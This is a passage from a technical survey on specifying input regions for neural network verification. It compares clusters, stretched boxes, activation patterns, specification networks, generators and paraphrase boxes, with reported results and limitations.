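The methods in the previous section keep the balls around the data and try to check them with less work. Other researchers have changed the regions themselves, hoping to include more of the inputs a network will receive. Some merge training points into clusters or stretch each ball as far as they can without changing the network's answer. Others define a region by the network's hidden units, or use a second network to recognise or generate valid inputs. For text, where a small ball may contain no other sentence, researchers build boxes around paraphrases.

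### Clusters of training points

*DeepSafe* (Gopinath, Katz and colleagues, 2017) replaced many small balls with fewer, larger ones. It started from k-means clustering, which divides points into k groups so that each point belongs to the group with the nearest centre. It set k to the number of labels, then kept splitting clusters with mixed labels until each cluster had only one. Each cluster's region is a ball around its centre, with a radius equal to the average distance of its points from the centre. Using the largest distance would cover all the points, but it would also extend the ball to the edge of the cluster, where another class is most likely to begin.

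The specification requires the network to assign the cluster's label to every input in the ball. This is right only if every input in the ball has that label, which Gopinath and colleagues state as a hypothesis. A ball around one image needs the same assumption, but over a much smaller region.

For one ACAS Xu network, about 2.7 million labelled inputs formed 7,246 clusters. The verifier had up to 12 hours for each of the 40 densest clusters. It proved 18 safe and found counterexamples in 6. For most of the others, it ran out of time on at least one wrong advisory. The network's developers then suggested keeping the intruder's heading and both speeds at values found in nearby data. With that limit, two of the six clusters had no counterexamples. Experts judged the remaining counterexamples to be genuine errors, but borderline and of little importance.

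The 18 proofs do not cover full clusters. The clusters are L2 balls, but the verifier could handle only the L1 distance, which adds up the sizes of the changes in all the coordinates. An L1 ball fits inside the L2 ball of the same radius, and in five dimensions it has only about 5% of the volume.

On MNIST, the 60,000 training images produced 4,524 clusters with several images and 3,029 with just one. A single-image cluster has radius zero, so its region contains only that image. In eight of the ten densest clusters, the verifier found counterexamples for all nine wrong digits, and in the other two it found them for eight of the nine. Clustering therefore shortened the description about eightfold, but the larger balls were too large for that network to pass verification.

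### Stretching the box around an image

A ball stops growing when it meets the nearest adversarial example, even if the network is robust in most other directions. MaRVeL, a system that Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen, in *Maximal Robust Neural Network Specifications via Oracle-guided Numerical Optimization*, describe, avoids this by giving each pixel its own interval. It searches for the largest box in which the network's answer stays the same:

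1. The box starts as the image alone.
2. A verifier finds the points in the box where the correct class has the smallest lead over another class.
3. An optimiser widens the intervals, favouring directions that increase this lead.
4. If the new box contains an adversarial example, MaRVeL returns to the last proved box and fixes the bounds that let the example in.
5. The search ends when no bound can move or further growth becomes too slow.

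In a two-dimensional example, the input is (0.075, 0.93), and the final box runs from 0.065 to 0.878 in the first dimension and from 0.649 to 1 in the second. In the first dimension, the box extends 0.01 below the input and 0.80 above it, so no single ε could describe it.

For an MNIST network with 100 hidden neurons, the intervals were 0.196 wide on average, compared with 0.073 for the largest ball the same verifier could prove robust. Each image took 42 minutes, so the whole training set would take almost five years on the same machine. The gain was smaller on a convolutional network for CIFAR-10, where the average width rose from 0.003 to 0.005.

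Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen measured the size of the boxes but not how many unseen images they contain. The boxes also extend as far as the network's output stays the same, whether or not it should. If a network labels many images of static as a 7, a box around a real 7 can grow to include some of them. The boxes are useful for describing the network's behaviour and can show which pixels it is sensitive to, but they are suitable as a requirement only to the extent that the images in each box should keep the same label.

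*VeNuS* (2022) also uses a verifier to guide the growth of a region. It reports regions that contain 10⁴⁰⁷ times as many distinct images as the corresponding balls, although their average diameter is only 1.28 times as large. These figures are compatible because the number of images in a box is the product of the numbers of brightness levels allowed for each pixel. Suppose one box allows 25 levels per pixel and a wider one allows 32, which is 1.28 times as many. With two pixels, the wider box contains 1,024 images instead of 625, or 1.64 times as many. With 784 pixels, the factor is 1.28⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁸⁴, and with the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 photograph, it is about 10³²⁹.

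Reaching 10⁴⁰⁷ with 3,072 values would take a factor of about 1.36 per value. Averaging may explain the difference, because a few enormous ratios can dominate the average count while hardly affecting the average diameter.

Such counts greatly exaggerate the practical gain. Nearly all the additional images show the same digit with slightly different noise. A ball of radius 0.1 made 1.28 times as wide in every direction would reach only 0.128 from its centre, and different MNIST digits are much further apart than that.

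### Patterns of hidden units

Two images of a handwritten 1 can be far apart in pixel values and still have similar effects inside a network. Geng and colleagues used this in 2022 to define regions of inputs by neural activation patterns. For a given input, a ReLU unit in the hidden layers is on if its output is positive and off if its output is zero. A neural activation pattern marks each unit 1 for "must be on", 0 for "must be off" or * for "either". The region consists of all inputs that meet these requirements, so it has no centre or radius.

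The pattern for a class depends on its training images and a threshold δ, which must be above one half. A unit gets a 1 if at least a share δ of the images turn it on, a 0 if at least a share δ leave it off, and a * otherwise. The table shows an invented example with four hidden units and 100 training images of the digit 1.

| Unit | Images that turn it on | Symbol at δ = 1 | Symbol at δ = 0.95 |
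|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Third | 96 | * | 1 |
| Fourth | 60 | * | * |

At δ = 1 the pattern is ⟨1, 0, *, *⟩, and all 100 images follow it. At δ = 0.95 it is ⟨1, 0, 1, *⟩, which excludes the four images that leave the third unit off. Lowering δ adds conditions, so the region shrinks and becomes easier to verify, but it contains fewer real digits.

In a real network, the losses add up over hundreds of units. For the digit 1, Geng and colleagues counted how many of MNIST's test images followed the pattern at four thresholds:

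| δ | Test images of a 1 that follow the pattern (of 1,135) | Test images of other digits that follow it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1,124 (99%) | 8 |
| 0.99 | 959 (84%) | 0 |
| 0.95 | 456 (40%) | 0 |
| 0.90 | 126 (11%) | 0 |

At δ = 0.99, Marabou proved that the network classifies every pixel grid that follows the pattern as a 1. This region includes 84% of the unseen images of a 1, whereas balls around the training images contained none of the test images. At δ = 1, the pattern was too loose. Even among inputs within 0.2 of one image, Marabou found counterexamples for four of the nine wrong digits and ran out of time on three others.

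In 2024, Geng and colleagues looked for conditions that the proof doesn't need. Their simplest practical method takes the full pattern and replaces one unit's symbol with a *. If the verifier can still prove the property, the * stays, and otherwise the old symbol returns. The method then moves on to the next unit. This gave much shorter patterns that cover more test images:

| Digit | Units with a condition, before and after | Test images covered, before and after |
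|---|---|---|
| 0 | 751 → 480 | 80.51% → 98.78% |
| 1 | 745 → 491 | 85.11% → 98.59% |
| 4 | 712 → 506 | 80.24% → 97.45% |

The method ran the verifier once for each condition in the original pattern, with a ten-minute limit per run, so a digit could take about five days. A faster version, which tests random groups of units together, ran the verifier only 25 to 33 times per digit and still reached about 93% coverage.

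The other seven digits are missing from the table because verification failed or ran out of time. The proved regions therefore contain about 3,040 of MNIST's 10,000 test images, up from none but still less than a third.

For ImageNet photographs, they estimated patterns without a verifier because the network was too large to verify. When they used gradients to choose the units, the patterns covered between 44% and 87% of the test images in five classes. The patterns also rejected every adversarial example from two standard attacks. However, those attacks only tried to fool the network. An attacker who knew the pattern would look for a misclassified image that also follows it, and only a proof can rule out such an image.

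### When the network helps to define its own specification

The regions depend on the hidden units of the network the engineer wants to check, so the engineer may learn little from a successful proof. If a network has a hidden unit that is on exactly when it answers 1, the pattern "this unit is on" would pass verification however badly the network was trained. The pattern would also cover every image the network labels as a 1, including any that are just static.

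The labels of real images provide an outside check on the patterns. At δ = 0.99, 7,815 of the 10,000 test images followed the pattern of their own digit, and only 24 followed the pattern of a different one. Geng and colleagues also proved that no input can follow the patterns of two digits at that threshold, although at δ = 1 they could construct inputs that followed any two patterns at once. These checks make it unlikely that the patterns are arbitrary. But because they cover only real images and overlaps between digits, they don't exclude static from the regions, and Geng and colleagues acknowledge that meaningless images can follow a pattern.

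Coverage also doesn't imply robustness. A test image can follow the pattern while an adversarial example right next to it does not. One experiment used seven images whose balls contained known adversarial examples. When only the inputs in each ball that followed the right digit's pattern were considered, six of the seven images passed verification at a radius of 0.3. The network hadn't changed and still misclassified the adversarial examples, but the new specification excluded them.

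That could still be useful in a system that checks the pattern for each input as it arrives. A bank could accept a digit automatically if it follows a proved pattern and send it to a clerk if it doesn't. Altered digits that break the pattern would also go to the clerk. At δ = 0.99, about 22% of ordinary test images followed none of the ten patterns and would need the clerk, although the shorter patterns would reduce this for three digits.

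Retraining the network changes what its hidden units do, so the engineer needs new patterns each time. A specification based on these patterns also can't be reused for another network, whereas the table of distances and speeds for ACAS Xu applies to dozens of networks.

### A second network as judge

A separately trained network can recognise the inputs that count without relying on the network under test. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, call this a specification network. If f controls a car and g detects stop signs, the requirement is:

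for all x, g(x) = "yes" implies f(x) = "decelerate".

The verifier receives both networks and searches for an image on which g detects a stop sign but f doesn't brake, so nobody has to describe a stop sign in pixels.

Xie and colleagues used an autoencoder to check whether an image resembles the training data at all. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then rebuilds an approximation of the input from them. One trained on digits usually rebuilds digits well but static badly, so the requirement applies only to images that differ from their rebuilt versions by at most a chosen amount.

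They ran 2,200 checks on small networks for MNIST and German traffic signs. One property required f to output class c whenever a detector for that class returned yes. Every traffic sign network satisfied it, perhaps because the researchers had shrunk the images to 256 values each. On MNIST, the verifier found counterexamples to every property, except in one check that timed out. The researchers hadn't trained the networks to satisfy any of these properties, so the failures are not surprising.

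The autoencoder made counterexamples more useful. When the specification required high confidence on all inputs, the counterexamples were often random noise and none looked like a digit. With the autoencoder, the counterexamples shown in the paper look much more like handwriting.

The judge, g, can make two kinds of error with very different consequences. If g detects a stop sign in an image of static, the verifier may report a counterexample, and a person can look at it and see that g is wrong. If g misses a real stop sign, the requirement doesn't apply to that image, and the proof succeeds without covering it. A detector that never detects anything makes every proof succeed. Xie and colleagues recommend training g on different data from f, and preferably with a different design, so that the two are less likely to make the same mistakes. They also suggest that regulators could supply reference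 networks.

In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues studied a network from Audi that suggests where a car should drive next. Their judge is less independent because it uses the network's own late hidden layers to recognise conditions such as "the road bends to the right". This makes verification much easier, because the verifier needs to analyse only the last few layers. They proved that when the judge detects a right-hand bend, the network never suggests steering far to the left, but they couldn't prove that it never suggests driving straight on.

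The proof also assumes that hidden values stay within the range observed on the training data, so the car must check this while it drives. For some conditions, such as traffic in the next lane, the judge was hardly more accurate than chance. The late layers had probably discarded that information because the network's output didn't depend on it.

If the judge is imperfect, Cheng and colleagues propose a statistical guarantee of 1 − γ, where γ is the probability that an input meets the condition and the judge misses it. This figure can be misleadingly high when the condition is rare. If 1% of images show a sharp bend and the judge misses a fifth of those, γ is 0.002 and the guarantee is 99.8%, even though the proof leaves out one in five images of sharp bends.

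### Inputs from a generator

A generator is a network G that turns a short list of numbers z, called latent variables, into an image. An engineer can limit z to a set Z and require

for all z in Z, class(f(G(z))) = y.

The verifier treats G followed by f as one network, as in the competition benchmark that joins an image generator to an MNIST classifier. The precondition has only two bounds per latent variable, instead of two per pixel of each training image.

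For the uniformly grey images from an earlier section, a generator G that gives every pixel the same brightness z, with z between 0.3 and 0.7, describes the whole line of greys with two bounds. But it can't produce a grey image with one slightly darker pixel. To cover such images, the engineer can let the verifier change each pixel of G(z) by up to ε. If G produces exactly the images on the manifold, the specification covers the tube M^ε exactly, which no practical number of balls around real images could do.

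Such a generator is hard to find. If it has never learned to draw a seven with a bar, the proof does not cover barred sevens. The generator may also draw shapes halfway between a 2 and an 8, which have no correct label. An engineer can estimate how much is missing by searching for the generated image closest to each held-out image. The share of held-out images for which the search finds a generated image within ε is a cautious estimate of coverage, because the search may miss the closest match.

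The engineer must also decide how far the latent variables may vary. *Verification of deep probabilistic models* (2018) points out that extreme latent values can make a model produce garbage, so demanding correct behaviour for all of them is pointless. But tight limits leave out normal images. If a generator has 14 independent latent variables that follow the standard normal distribution, limiting each to between −2 and 2 keeps only 52% of its output, while limits of −3 and 3 keep 96%.

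*VeriFlow* (2024) lets the engineer directly choose the total probability of the region to verify, which contains the most typical inputs. It uses a flow model, a reversible generator that also gives the probability density of every image. The model is designed so that this region can be described by linear conditions on the latent variables, which verifiers can handle. Counterexamples then come from inputs that are typical under the model. The region is still defined by a density threshold, so it excludes rare but real digits, and the learned density may be wrong.

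Other studies use latent variables with a recognisable meaning. *Robustness Certification of Generative Models* (2020) considers a straight line between two points in a generator's latent space, along which a face gradually turns. Its method can check whether a classifier for "is bald" gives the same answer for every face on the line, and it handles networks with nearly 100,000 neurons. Turning a head changes far more pixels than any small ball allows. But each proof covers only the faces the generator produces along one line.

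*Generate and Verify* (2020) divides the ranges of such variables into cells and maps where a perception network passes verification. An engineer can read this map much as an aircraft engineer reads a range of distances and speeds, if the generator's images match the variables.

### Boxes around paraphrases

Balls work even less well for text. A classifier usually receives a sentence as an embedding, a list of numbers that another program computes. Most lists of numbers don't correspond to any sentence, so a ball around one embedding may contain no other sentence's embedding, as *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (2025) notes. A proof of robustness for such a ball would not cover any other sentence that a person could type.

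*NLP Verification* (2024) compares balls with hyper-rectangles, which are boxes that can have a different width in each direction. An engineer can build one around a sentence by computing the embeddings of the sentence and several paraphrases, then taking the lowest and highest value of each coordinate. Suppose a sentence has the two-number embedding (0.20, 0.50), and three paraphrases have (0.30, 0.55), (0.45, 0.47) and (0.60, 0.52). An L∞ ball of radius 0.05 around the original contains none of the paraphrases. A ball that contains all three must have a radius of at least 0.40, which gives it an area of at least 0.64. The hyper-rectangle runs from 0.20 to 0.60 in one direction and from 0.47 to 0.55 in the other, so its area is 0.032.

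The difference grows quickly with the number of dimensions, for the same reason as in *VeNuS*. In an embedding of 30 numbers, a box half as wide as the ball in every direction has about a billionth of the ball's volume, so the verifier has far less empty space to search for counterexamples.

A box can also surround all the sentences of one class. If it contains sentences from another class, *NLP Verification* considers shrinking it until it excludes them, or splitting the class into clusters with a box for each. The convex hull of the embeddings would fit more closely, but most verifiers work with boxes. Very small regions don't solve the problem, because they contain almost no sentence embeddings.

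Even in a well-fitted box, most points are not the embedding of any sentence. In the example, (0.60, 0.47) lies inside the box but may not correspond to a sentence. The counterexamples in the verifier competition's sentence benchmark were likewise lists of numbers that might not correspond to any text. If an engineer cares only about 20 known paraphrases, running the classifier on all 20 is simpler and gives an exact answer. A box is worthwhile only if it also contains the embeddings of paraphrases that nobody has collected.

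This requires trusting two programs that the proof doesn't cover. The paraphrases must keep the meaning, and the embedding must keep different meanings apart. If "I am a robot" and "I am not a robot" have similar embeddings, both may fall in the same box, and the specification would then require the same answer for both.

### Comparing the descriptions

All of these methods still require a definition of the data manifold. Clusters still approximate it from the training data, with a stronger assumption about labels. With stretched boxes and activation patterns, part of the definition depends on the network under test. With specification networks and generators, it depends on another learned network. Boxes around paraphrases depend on the embedding program and the source of the paraphrases.

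| Description | Length | Unseen inputs covered | What must be trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balls around training images | 94 million bounds for MNIST | Practically no MNIST test images at usual radii | Labels hold within ε of each image |
| Clusters | 7,553 centres and radii for MNIST | Not measured | Every input in a cluster's ball has its label |
| Stretched boxes | 1,568 separate bounds per MNIST image | Not measured | Labels hold as far as the network's answer does |
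| Activation patterns | About 500 conditions per digit, plus the tested network | 97% to 99% for three digits, no proof for the other seven | The tested network's hidden units separate real digits from other inputs |
| Specification network | One line, plus about 8,000 weights for an MNIST detector | Whatever the judge accepts | The judge misses few relevant inputs |
| Generator | Two bounds per latent variable, plus the generator | Whatever the generator can produce, and nearby inputs if the specification allows changes | The generator draws the full range of real inputs with the right labels |
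| Boxes around paraphrases | 60 bounds per sentence for an embedding of 30 numbers | Sentences whose embeddings fall inside the box | The paraphrases and the embedding preserve meaning |
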